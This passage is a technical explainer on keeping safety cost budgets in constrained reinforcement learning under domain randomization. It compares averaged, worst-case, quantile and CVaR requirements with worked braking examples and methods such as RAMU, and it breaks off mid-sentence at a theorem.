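# Domain randomization for keeping safety constraints across a range of simulator parameters

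## Constrained reinforcement learning and simulators with adjustable physics

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. This is difficult on a real robot because errors break things and training can take millions of trials, so engineers often train in a physics simulator and copy the finished controller to the robot. The simulator's friction, masses and motor strengths never quite match the real ones, so a controller that rarely falls in simulation may fall often in reality. A common remedy, domain randomization, trains one controller under many settings of the simulator's physics, in the hope that the real robot will behave like one of them. Safety requires something more precise, namely a numerical limit on accidents and a statement of the settings under which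 the controller stays within it.

### Reward, cost and budget

The mathematics starts from the Markov decision process, which models control as a sequence of steps. At each step the system is in a state s, which for a walking robot includes its joint angles, joint speeds and tilt. The controller chooses an action a, such as a target angle for each joint. The transition model p(s′ | s, a) represents the physics by giving the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The policy π(a | s) is the controller, usually a neural network, and gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward r(s, a) scores each step for progress on the task. An episode is one run from a starting state to a finish.

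A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost c(s, a), which is zero or positive and marks unsafe events such as collisions. It also adds a budget d, the most expected total cost allowed. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, state the resulting problem in its standard form:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

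The expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the randomness in the transition model. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight so that an infinite sum stays finite.

A cost budget lets the designer set the limit on accidents directly. If the designer instead subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, they have to guess the multiple and learn only after training how many accidents result.

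*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses running tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of simulated safety tests. The cost is 1 on every step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25, so a policy may exceed the speed limit on an average of up to 25 steps per episode. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate undiscounted total cost, but the algorithms train on discounted cost, and the two can differ greatly. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight of one at the start.

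Many training methods enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as a price on cost. The policy trains to maximize J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), and after each round λ moves by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where α is a step size. While cost exceeds d the price climbs, and avoiding cost gains weight in the policy's training; once cost drops below d the price falls and reward regains its weight. With d = 25 and α = 0.01, a policy whose cost is 40 raises λ by 0.15 per round. The price adds up all past overspending, so it responds late. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that control engineers would recognize the rule as a pure integral controller, with that controller's usual faults: lag, overshoot, and a cost that keeps swinging above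 the budget and back. Variants that also respond to the present size of the violation and its rate of change damp the swings, but they need careful tuning.

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) introduced constraint-rectified policy optimization, which does not use a Lagrange multiplier. Each update is a step toward higher reward if the estimated cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, and a step toward lower cost otherwise.

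### What a budget on expected cost permits

C(π) is an average over episodes, so a policy can meet the budget even if some episodes exceed it. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, a policy has cost 0 in 90 episodes and cost 100 in another 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget of 25, but each of those 10 episodes has a cost four times the budget.

The same pattern appeared in trained policies. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards. Constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm, reached a mean cost of 19 over three training runs, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It also barely did the task, earning a return of 2.9 while three other algorithms earned about 25. Those three had mean costs of 47 to 52, so they exceeded even the ordinary budget. A Lagrange multiplier offers no direct protection against rare high-cost episodes,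 because its update uses only the mean cost.

A stricter requirement would limit the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train robots under such limits in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and note that a suitable choice of cost can make an expected-cost budget imply a probability limit, though the two are not equivalent. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, without discounting. Every episode with an unsafe step then costs at least 1, so a budget of 0.05 keeps the probability of such an episode at or below 5%. But a policy can meet the 5% limit and still exceed the budget. A robot that falls in 1% of episodes and lies on the floor for 500 steps each time has an expected cost of 5, a hundred times the budget. A budget of 25 puts no useful limit on the probability, since a policy could commit a few violations in every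 episode and still comply.

Theorems that promise safety "with high probability" are easy to misread. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ for a small chosen δ, every policy selected during learning meets its budget. The probability refers to randomness in the learning process, and the budget limits only expected accumulated cost, so a single run may exceed d. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy within its budget can also take isolated unsafe actions, and adds a check on each action as the policy runs.

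In their work on robots, As and colleagues keep the expected-cost definition. A policy is "safe" in this sense if its accidents are rare or minor enough on average.

### The sim-to-real gap

Training a robot in simulation involves two transition models, the simulator's and the real world's, instead of the single one assumed so far. A policy that satisfies C(π) ≤ d under the simulator's model may violate it under the real one.

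The sim-to-real gap includes both the difference between simulated and real dynamics and the change in behaviour that it causes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) treats these separately. Its "reality gap" covers differences in sensing and motion. For motion, it is the distance between the simulator's next-state probabilities and the real ones, averaged over the states and actions that occur in reality. Its "performance gap" is the absolute difference between a given policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is not, since a robust policy may do equally well under both kinds of physics. For a safety budget, the relevant measure is the corresponding difference in expected cost, with its sign kept, because the difference threatens the budget only when the cost is higher in reality than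 in simulation.

Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from wrong parameter values. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure and can drift over time. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulations often underestimate friction, which can produce motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Another part comes from physics that the simulator leaves out. Aljalbout and colleagues list, among other things, battery voltage that drops under load and lowers motor torque, links that bend, play in the gears, wear and heat. Domain randomization varies the simulator's parameters, so it directly addresses wrong values but may do nothing about missing physics.

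### Drawing new physics for each episode

Let ξ denote the simulator's adjustable physical parameters, such as the friction of the floor, the mass of each link, and the gain of each motor. Each value of ξ gives a different transition model p(s′ | s, a, ξ), so the expected reward J(π, ξ) and expected cost C(π, ξ) of a policy π also depend on ξ. Training draws ξ from a distribution μ over a set of allowed values Ξ, called the randomization range. As and colleagues describe μ as a prior for the real system's unknown parameters, meaning a belief about them before anyone has run the robot.

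The basic procedure adds little to ordinary training. At the start of an episode the program draws a fresh ξ from μ and sets the simulator to it. It then runs the current policy to the end of the episode with ξ fixed, and stores the result. The learning algorithm updates the policy on many such episodes together, and the cycle repeats. Leaving safety aside for the moment, the policy that comes out is one that aims to maximize

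$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big],$$

the expected reward averaged over the training distribution. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel, so each can have its own ξ at the same moment.

Drawing ξ once per episode is a convention, which Muratore and colleagues call the most common approach while noting that it lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. There are good practical reasons for it. Redrawing ξ at every step would make the training signal much noisier and would typically mean rebuilding the simulation each time. It can also produce unrealistic physics, such as stacked cubes that overlap or lose contact because their sizes change between steps. Because ξ is fixed within an episode, C(π, ξ) is the expected cost on a robot whose physics stays the same for the whole run. This describes a heavier payload well, but not a floor that changes from carpet to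 wet tile halfway across the room.

### Origins and present use

Domain randomization became well known through work on images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using crude rendered pictures with random textures, lights and camera positions. The network located objects in real webcam images to within about 1.5 cm on average, though it had trained on no real pictures of the scene. They hypothesized that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would look to the network like another variation.

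Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied domain randomization to physics. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters. Each link's mass ranged from a quarter of its default value to four times that value, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times. Most parameters were sampled once per episode, but sensor noise and the time between actions varied at every step. The policy did not receive ξ as an input, because ξ can't be read directly from a real robot. It was a recurrent network, whose internal memory let it infer something about the physics from how the arm and puck had responded so far.

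On the real arm this policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A network without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials when trained with randomization, and in none of 10 when trained without it. So randomization accounts for most of the improvement and memory seems to add the rest, though the trials were few. Success meant only that the puck arrived. Peng and colleagues set no cost or budget, so their experiment doesn't show how randomization affects whether a policy stays within a safety limit.

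The idea predates both papers. Muratore and colleagues trace it to the 1990s, when Nick Jakobi and others added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and arguably became the first to transfer a controller from simulation to a robot. Tobin and colleagues credit earlier groups with varying friction and other physical properties.

Aljalbout and colleagues count domain randomization among the most widely used ways to make a policy robust to the gap between simulation and reality, and cite dexterous hands, four-legged robots and champion-level drone racing among its results. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, extend the discussion to humanoids. They also note two weaknesses: engineers still choose the randomization ranges largely by experience, and on one four-legged robot, randomizing the dynamics was not enough until the engineers also improved the simulator's model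 of the motors.

### For which parameter values does the budget hold?

Domain randomization has a less reassuring record when the problem includes a cost. As and colleagues used ordinary domain randomization to train policies for a small remote-controlled race car and for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. In simulation, the policies kept their expected cost, averaged over the training distribution, within the budget. On the hardware, in five trials with the car and ten with the Go1, they exceeded it by a wide margin. As and colleagues give two general reasons why simulation can underestimate the cost. An average over many settings can hide those with high costs, and a simulator only approximates the real world at any setting.

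A trained policy π meets its safety budget d at the simulator parameters ξ where its cost C(π, ξ) ≤ d. These values may make up all of the range Ξ or much less, and "the budget holds" has several meanings depending on how much of Ξ they must cover. The choice of Ξ matters just as much, since a narrow range is easier to satisfy but less likely to include the real robot. For example, a walking policy might stay within budget on every floor from rubber to dry tile but exceed it on wet tile. If wet tile makes up 2% of the training distribution, it may barely affect the average cost, even though the robot may be used in a kitchen, where wet tile is common.

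## What it means for a budget to hold across a range

A policy's expected cost C(π, ξ) varies with the simulator parameters ξ over the randomization range Ξ. A requirement that applies a fixed budget d to the whole range therefore has to specify how much of Ξ must have expected cost below d, and how far the cost may exceed d elsewhere.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) divides earlier work into methods that meet a constraint on average over a distribution of tasks and methods that meet it on every task. A task here can be a value of friction or joint damping. Two common compromises are to tolerate violations on a small share of the distribution and to give extra weight in the average to the dynamics that use the most of the safety budget.

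All of these requirements deal with uncertainty about ξ and leave out randomness within an episode. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) also makes this distinction.

### Four requirements

The averaged budget limits the mean cost over the training distribution μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big] \le d.$$

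An engineer gets this requirement by running an ordinary constrained algorithm on a randomized simulator and changing nothing else.

The worst-case budget limits the cost at every parameter value in the range:

$$\sup_{\xi\in\Xi} C(\pi,\xi) \le d,$$

where "sup" means the maximum, or the lowest ceiling if the curve never quite reaches one. The distribution μ does not appear. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) defines the same quantity for a general set of transition models, as the highest expected constraint cost that any model in the set produces. A decision problem with a budget of this kind is a robust constrained MDP.

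The quantile budget requires the cost to stay within d on at least a share 1 − δ of the distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\le d\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) applies the idea to reward. It seeks a policy and a return that the policy will reach with probability 1 − δ, and gives 0.05 as a typical value of δ.

The risk-weighted budget limits the mean cost over the costliest share α of the distribution. This mean is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR:

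$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big] = \min_{s}\Big\{\, s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[\max(0,\; C(\pi,\xi)-s)\big]\Big\} \le d.$$

The minimizing s is a cost level that separates the costliest share α from the rest. The second term adds the average amount by which costs in that share exceed s. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) was an early use of CVaR over simulator parameters. It maximized the average return over the worst few percent of simulated models, a softer version of the worst-case objective in robust control.

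At α = 1 the CVaR is the mean cost, and as α shrinks it rises toward the highest cost in the distribution. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved for financial losses that the CVaR changes continuously with α and never rises as α grows.

*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives an equivalent definition of CVaR that is useful when μ is in doubt. CVaR is the highest mean cost that can result from reweighting the outcomes, if no outcome's probability is multiplied by more than 1/α. With α = 0.2, a risk-weighted budget therefore holds exactly when the averaged budget holds under every distribution that makes no group of floors more than five times as likely as μ does.

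### Which requirement implies which

A policy that meets the worst-case budget also meets the other three. If no cost in the range exceeds d, no average of those costs can exceed d, and the share within budget is 100%.

The risk-weighted budget implies the averaged one, because the mean over the costliest share is at least as high as the overall mean. It also implies the quantile budget with δ = α. If a share α or more of the distribution had costs above d, every cost in the costliest share α would be above d, so their mean would be too, which would violate the risk-weighted budget.

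The averaged and quantile budgets do not imply each other. If d = 25, a policy with a cost of 27 on 90% of the distribution and zero on the rest has a mean cost of 24.3, so it meets the averaged budget even though it exceeds d on 90% of the distribution. A policy with zero cost on 95% of the distribution and a cost of 1,000 on the rest meets the quantile budget with δ = 0.05, but its mean cost is 50.

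An averaged budget does put a weak limit on high costs, through Markov's inequality. Let A be the set of parameter values at which the policy costs at least k·d, for some k above 1. Costs are never negative, so leaving out everything outside A can only lower the mean:

$$d \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\,\mathbf{1}_{\xi\in A}\big] \;\ge\; k\,d\;\mu(A).$$

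Here the indicator **1** equals 1 inside A and 0 outside, and μ(A) is the share of the distribution in A. Dividing by k·d gives μ(A) ≤ 1/k. With d = 25, at most a tenth of the distribution can have a cost of 250 or more. Up to a fortieth can have a cost of 1,000, which without discounting means a violation at every step of a 1,000-step episode. No tighter general bound exists, since a policy that has a cost of k·d on a share 1/k of the distribution and zero elsewhere meets the averaged budget.

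By the same inequality, an engineer who wants the cost within d on a share 1 − δ of the distribution can train for an averaged budget of δ·d. For d = 25 and δ = 0.05, that is a mean cost of 1.25, which is sufficient but may be much stricter than necessary.

If the range contains only M equally likely parameter values, an averaged budget of d limits the cost at each value to M·d, since a higher cost at any one value would push the mean above d by itself. A continuous range has no such limit, because a single friction value has probability zero and its cost does not affect the mean.

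### A braking example

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle picks one speed v without knowing the floor's friction f, and must then stop within 5 m. Its braking distance is v²/(2 × 9.81 × f), so it stops in time if v² ≤ 98.1·f. Friction is uniform on [0.4, 0.8], an overshoot has a cost of 1, a successful stop has a cost of 0, and the budget is d = 0.1. Reward rises with speed, so the best policy is the highest speed within the budget.

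At speed v, the vehicle overshoots on every floor with friction below v²/98.1. The averaged budget allows overshoots on a tenth of the range, where friction is below 0.44, so the top speed is √(98.1 × 0.44) = 6.57 m/s. An overshoot is certain on those floors, so the expected cost there is ten times the budget. By Markov's inequality with k = 10, a tenth is the largest share of the range that can reach ten times the budget.

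Under the worst-case budget, no floor may have a cost above 0.1. The cost on any floor is either 0 or 1, so it has to be 0 on every floor, and the top speed is √(98.1 × 0.4) = 6.26 m/s.

The risk-weighted budget limits the mean cost over the worst 20% of floors to 0.1. If the vehicle overshoots on a share p of the range, with p below 0.2, that mean is p/0.2. The budget therefore requires p ≤ 0.02, so the vehicle may overshoot only where friction is below 0.408, and its top speed is about 6.33 m/s.

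A quantile budget with δ = 0.05 permits overshoots when friction is below 0.42, which allows a speed of 6.42 m/s. With δ = 0.1, it would match the averaged budget exactly, because every overshoot has the same cost.

A common shortcut for CVaR, taking the mean of all costs at or above the (1 − α) quantile, gives the wrong value in this example. At 6.33 m/s the vehicle stops in time on 98% of floors, so the 80th percentile of cost is 0. Every floor has a cost of at least 0, so the shortcut averages over the whole range and returns 0.02 instead of 0.1. Using it would allow 6.57 m/s, the same speed as the plain average allows. Acerbi and Tasche explain that the usual definitions agree when losses vary continuously but can differ when the loss distribution has jumps. The minimum formula above is correct in both cases.

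Suppose the engineer keeps the range and changes only the distribution. In one version, slippery floors are common, and the density falls linearly to zero at 0.8. In another, floors with good grip are common, and the density rises linearly from zero at 0.4.

| Requirement | Uniform | Mostly slippery | Mostly good grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 6.57 m/s | 6.42 m/s | 7.19 m/s |
| Quantile, δ = 0.05 | 6.42 m/s | 6.34 m/s | 6.93 m/s |
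| Risk-weighted, worst 20% | 6.33 m/s | 6.30 m/s | 6.69 m/s |
| Worst-case | 6.26 m/s | 6.26 m/s | 6.26 m/s |

The speed allowed by the averaged budget varies by more than 0.7 m/s on the same set of floors. The speed allowed by the risk-weighted budget varies by about 0.4 m/s, and the speed allowed by the worst-case budget does not vary.

The worst-case budget depends on the ends of the range instead. If the range starts at 0.3, the worst-case speed drops to 5.42 m/s and the averaged speed drops to 5.86 m/s under a uniform distribution. This is the usual drawback of a wider range, which *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as making learning harder and possibly making policies more cautious.

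But widening the range to run from 0.4 to 1.0 raises the averaged speed from 6.57 to 6.72 m/s, because the new floors are easy and dilute the overshoots on the slippery ones. An engineer who adds easy conditions to be thorough may therefore make the robot less safe in the hard ones. The worst-case speed stays at 6.26 m/s.

The worst-case budget still limits only expected cost. For example, a vehicle could drive at 20 m/s on one run in ten, chosen at random, and at 6.26 m/s on the rest. Its expected cost would be exactly 0.1 on every floor, so it would meet the budget.

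### Arguments over which requirement to use

The averaged budget is popular because it is easy to train for. Every simulated episode with a freshly drawn ξ gives an unbiased estimate of the quantity to be controlled, and existing algorithms need no changes. The averaged budget also makes sense for a fleet, because if a manufacturer sells a thousand robots whose floors together match μ, it controls the total number of accidents. But each robot works on its own floor, and fewer accidents on other floors don't make its owner any safer. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that an autonomous car avoids crashing on average.

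The worst-case budget does hold for each robot whose physics lies in the range, and nobody has to justify a choice of μ. But a single extreme value can determine the whole policy. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car designed never to crash would stay in the garage. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) says that one chance-constrained approach, which tolerates a small probability of failure, arose from the complaint that robust decision problems are too restrictive.

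A worst-case budget also covers only the dynamics that the simulator can produce. A small counterexample by As and colleagues shows this. In one setting of the example, two actions can lead to a state that gives reward 1 and cost 1 at every later step. The more rewarding action leads there with probability 0.55 in simulation and 0.60 in reality, and the other with probability 0.50 in simulation and 0.55 in reality. With γ = 0.9, reaching that state costs 9 in total, and the budget is 4.95. The more rewarding action therefore has an expected cost of 4.95 in simulation and 5.40 in reality. All the simulated environments are identical, so a policy that takes this action passes all four requirements but breaks the budget on the real system.

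The quantile budget limits the probability that a new robot, with physics drawn from μ, exceeds its budget, which a buyer or regulator might want to know. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) derives guarantees of this type from a sample of parameter values. The objection is that the quantile budget ignores the size of a violation. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers over three outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One has costs of 1, 2 and 3, and the other has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion. Ranking them by 70th-percentile cost favors the second controller, because 1.99 is less than 2. They accept limits on probability for yes-or-no events such as a collision, so the quantile budget is sensible in the braking example.

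Another objection to maximizing a percentile of return is computational. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a proof by Erick Delage and Shie Mannor that the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty in the parameters. No known method solves every problem of that class efficiently.

CVaR accounts for the size of violations, and the engineer can adjust α to move gradually between the mean and the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone defend it with six axioms for a sensible measure of risk. Under one of them, subadditivity, the risk of running two robots together should be no greater than the sum of the risks of running each alone. CVaR satisfies all six, while a quantile fails subadditivity. This is a good argument against quantiles, but not for choosing CVaR over the mean or the worst case, which also satisfy all six.

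CVaR can also give inconsistent assessments over time. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a plan's CVaR is acceptable from every state the robot could be in after one step, yet unacceptable at the start. They recommend applying the risk measure at each step and nesting the results, which removes the inconsistency but makes the final number harder to interpret.

Queeney and Benosman use a nested measure of this kind. They prove their constraint equivalent to an averaged constraint under the worst of a family of reweighted distributions. However, their analysis assumes the dynamics are drawn independently at each state and action, and their budget no longer limits the mean cost over, say, the most slippery fifth of floors. The plain CVaR definition better fits a robot that stays on one unknown floor for a whole episode.

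### Parameter values at which no policy is safe

Suppose the braking vehicle must arrive at 7 m/s. It can stop in time only if friction is at least 0.50, so on about a quarter of the range it will overshoot whatever it does. The worst-case cost is then 1 for every policy, so training on that cost cannot favor a vehicle that brakes as hard as it can over one that never brakes. CVaR over the worst 20% of floors is also 1 for both. The average cost does differ, at about 0.25 for the vehicle that brakes and 1 for the one that doesn't, but 0.25 is still above the budget of 0.1. A quantile budget with δ = 0.25 is just achievable.

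*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure for a car that starts too fast to keep its grip in an extreme snowstorm. If training concentrates on such impossible cases, the car never learns to drive in good weather. Their method looks for the largest subset of parameter values on which some policy is safe, and requires safety only there. The safety requirement then covers a smaller range, so the operator needs some other protection in a snowstorm.

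Even if each parameter value in a range has a safe policy, there may be no single policy that is safe for all of them. For example, suppose two robots are identical except that one has its steering motor wired backwards, and each has a ledge on its left. Each can stay safe by turning right, but the command that turns one robot right turns the other left, so no fixed rule from the current state to an action is safe for both. To avoid this problem, So and colleagues give the policy the true parameter value as an input, but real robots rarely have that information.

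Ni and Kamgarpour exclude such cases by assuming that some single policy satisfies the constraint on every task with a margin to spare. They note that the best policy for one task may violate the constraint on another. In the steering example, a robot could get around the problem by giving a tiny command, watching which way it turns, and remembering the result.

### Policies that infer the physics during an episode

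A history-dependent policy (one with memory) can infer something about the hidden ξ from earlier movements in the episode, as the puck-pushing network of Peng and colleagues did. For simplicity, As and colleagues analyze only memoryless policies, though they acknowledge that only history-dependent policies are formally complete in this setting. The four definitions apply to both kinds, since a policy with memory still has one expected cost C(π, ξ) at each ξ.

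Memory can greatly reduce the performance lost to a strict budget. Suppose the braking vehicle can choose its speed again after tapping its brakes, which measures friction exactly and without penalty. It can then drive at √(98.1·f), which ranges from 6.26 m/s on the most slippery floor to 8.86 m/s on the best one. It never overshoots, so it meets the worst-case budget, and its average speed under the uniform distribution is 7.64 m/s, which is still faster than the memoryless vehicle under the averaged budget. Much of the caution that critics blame on worst-case requirements comes from not knowing ξ, and a policy with memory can remove some of that uncertainty.

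If the budget limits only the average across floors, though, a policy with memory can recognize the dynamics and use the whole budget on the floors where an accident increases reward the most, while driving carefully on the others.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) analyses how much memory helps with reward. The simulator contains M environments, one of which matches reality exactly. The paper compares the policy with memory that has the highest average reward over all M environments with the best policy for the real system, running both on that system. Over an episode of H steps, the first policy's shortfall in total reward grows roughly as √H, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer. If the environments differ enough for the policy to tell them apart, the shortfall grows only as a power of log H. Without memory,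 the shortfall can grow in proportion to H.

The proof uses the same arithmetic as the M·d cap on cost. It constructs a policy that learns about its environment as it acts and has a shortfall of at most G in each of the M environments. The policy with the highest average reward therefore has an average shortfall of at most G, so its shortfall in any one environment is at most M·G.

This result does not carry over to safety, because it concerns reward and includes no cost constraint. It also assumes that the robot can reach any state from any other within a bounded expected time. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the shortfall can again grow in proportion to H. A robot that has fallen down a staircase, or a car that has hit a wall, cannot return to where it was, so the assumption rules out many of the accidents that a safety budget is meant to limit.

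The robot must also stay safe while it is still learning the value of ξ. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) observes that methods for adapting to hidden friction or gravity typically have no explicit safety mechanism during adaptation. Its policy receives a short list of numbers fitted to recent movements, and a separate filter blocks actions it predicts to be unsafe.

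How much early accidents count toward the budget depends on the cost measure. Kwon and colleagues limit the long-run average cost per step, so a few early accidents have no effect if the robot recovers from them. The discounted cost C(π, ξ) gives the first steps the most weight, so if a policy identifies the floor by skidding on it, those skids count almost in full.

Ni and Kamgarpour combine a worst-case requirement with learning on the real system. In simulation, they train one policy that satisfies the constraint on every task and a set of near-optimal policies for individual tasks. The robot starts with the policy that satisfies the constraint on every task and shifts toward the specialized ones as it gathers data. Under their assumptions, every policy it uses during this shift meets the constraint with high probability.

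## Training for an averaged or risk-weighted budget

One round of training for an averaged budget, as in the baseline that As and colleagues use, has four steps:

1. Draw N parameter values ξ₁, …, ξ_N from the training distribution μ and give each simulated robot one of them.
2. Run the current policy on all N robots in parallel, recording states, actions, rewards and costs.
3. Pool the records and estimate a single number from them, the mean cost Ĉ over all N robots.
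4. Update the policy to raise reward minus λ times cost, then raise the multiplier λ if Ĉ is above the budget d and lower it if Ĉ is below.

Parallel simulation makes this training fast. As and colleagues ran a standard algorithm for 200 million steps in under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

Step 3 usually relies on a critic, a network that predicts the total future cost from a given state and action. The cost critic of As and colleagues does not receive ξ as an input, so it learns an average over the dynamics that produced the data. The multiplier update uses no information about which floor caused which cost. CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost, compares the same kind of averaged estimate with the budget.

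### How low costs offset high ones

The policy update in step 4 follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[\nabla J(\pi,\xi) - \lambda\,\nabla C(\pi,\xi)\big],$$

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy network's weights. The same λ multiplies the cost at every ξ, so a unit of expected cost has the same price on dry tile as on wet tile, and training removes cost wherever that loses the least reward. A carbon tax works in a similar way. It cuts emissions where cutting is cheapest, and the air next to the dirtiest plant may not improve at all.

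Suppose the budget is 25, and a policy has an expected cost of 10 on nine tenths of the floors and 160 on the slippery tenth. The pooled cost is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 160 = 25, so the multiplier λ does not change. Then suppose an update lowers the cost by 6 on the easy floors and raises it by 50 on the slippery ones. The pooled cost falls to 24.6 and λ falls slightly, even though a robot on a slippery floor now has an expected cost of 210.

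Using more robots would not stop low costs elsewhere from offsetting the high costs on wet tile, though it would reduce sampling noise. If wet tile makes up 2% of the distribution, about 27% of rounds with 64 robots contain no wet tile. With thousands of robots, nearly every round has its share.

A risk-weighted budget can use the same loop with a different number in step 3. In the example, the mean cost over the worst fifth of floors is (160 + 10)/2 = 85, far above 25, so the multiplier would keep rising until the policy drove more carefully on the slippery floors. EPOpt weights whole simulated models in this way, but for reward rather than cost. According to He and Xu, EPOpt also adapts its collection of models as real trajectories arrive.

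A single episode's cost depends on chance as well as physics, so the costliest episodes may not come from the most dangerous floors. If every floor in the range is equally safe, and each episode costs 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the expected cost is 10 at every ξ, but the costliest fifth of episodes averages 50. Ranking floors instead of episodes requires several episodes per ξ, or a critic that takes ξ as an input.

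### RAMU: reweighting perturbed transitions

Queeney and Benosman apply the risk weighting in the critic. Their method, risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), collects data in one training environment, which could be a real machine, and generates variations of the recorded transitions, so it needs no randomized simulator.

Each stored transition contains a state s, an action a, a reward, a cost and the next state s′. For each one, the program draws n random vectors x and computes n alternative next states, coordinate by coordinate:

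$$\tilde{s}'_i = s + (s' - s)(1 + x_i), \qquad x_i \sim \text{Uniform}[-2\epsilon,\, 2\epsilon].$$

Queeney and Benosman used n = 5 and ε = 0.10, so each coordinate's change grows or shrinks by up to 20%, and by 10% on average. If a cart moved from 1.00 m to 1.05 m, the alternatives put it between 1.04 m and 1.06 m. The robot never visits these states, which serve only to train the critics.

An ordinary cost critic learns by moving its prediction toward a target, which is the immediate cost plus γ times the predicted cost from the next state onward. RAMU computes one such target for each alternative next state, sorts the five from costliest to cheapest, and trains the critic on their weighted average. The weights come from a distortion function g:

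$$w_i = g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right) - g\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right), \qquad g_\eta(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \eta\big).$$

This g is the Wang transform, which comes from insurance pricing. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and η sets the degree of risk aversion. At η = 0 the five weights are equal, so the result is a plain mean.

The main experiments used η = 0.75. The highest-cost target then has weight g(0.2) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.2) + 0.75) = Φ(−0.09), or about 0.46. The next has weight g(0.4) − g(0.2), or about 0.69 − 0.46 = 0.23. The remaining weights are about 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. With cost targets of 30, 20, 15, 10 and 5, the plain mean is 16 and the weighted average is about 22. CVaR over the worst fifth would be 30, because it includes only the highest-cost target.

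The reward critic uses the same weights in reverse order, so the lowest reward target gets the largest weight. The policy then trains on the two critics as in any constrained algorithm. Queeney and Benosman used CRPO for this step.

Five samples give only a rough estimate of the Wang transform. If the targets were normally distributed, the exact transform at η = 0.75 would equal the mean plus 0.75 standard deviations, but the five-sample estimate would average only about 0.54 standard deviations above the mean, because five draws seldom include the extremes. The estimate converges to the exact value as the number of samples grows, though Queeney and Benosman saw no meaningful improvement from larger samples.

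The engineer also has to fix η before training. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) avoids this by training critics under domain randomization to predict the whole distribution of future reward and cost. The operator can then adjust the risk level after deployment.

### The equivalence theorem and its premises

Let μ_{s,a} be RAMU's distribution over transition models at a given state and action, which the random perturbations define. Let C_p(π) be the policy's expected cost under a complete transition model p. Queeney and Benosman prove that their constraint is equivalent to

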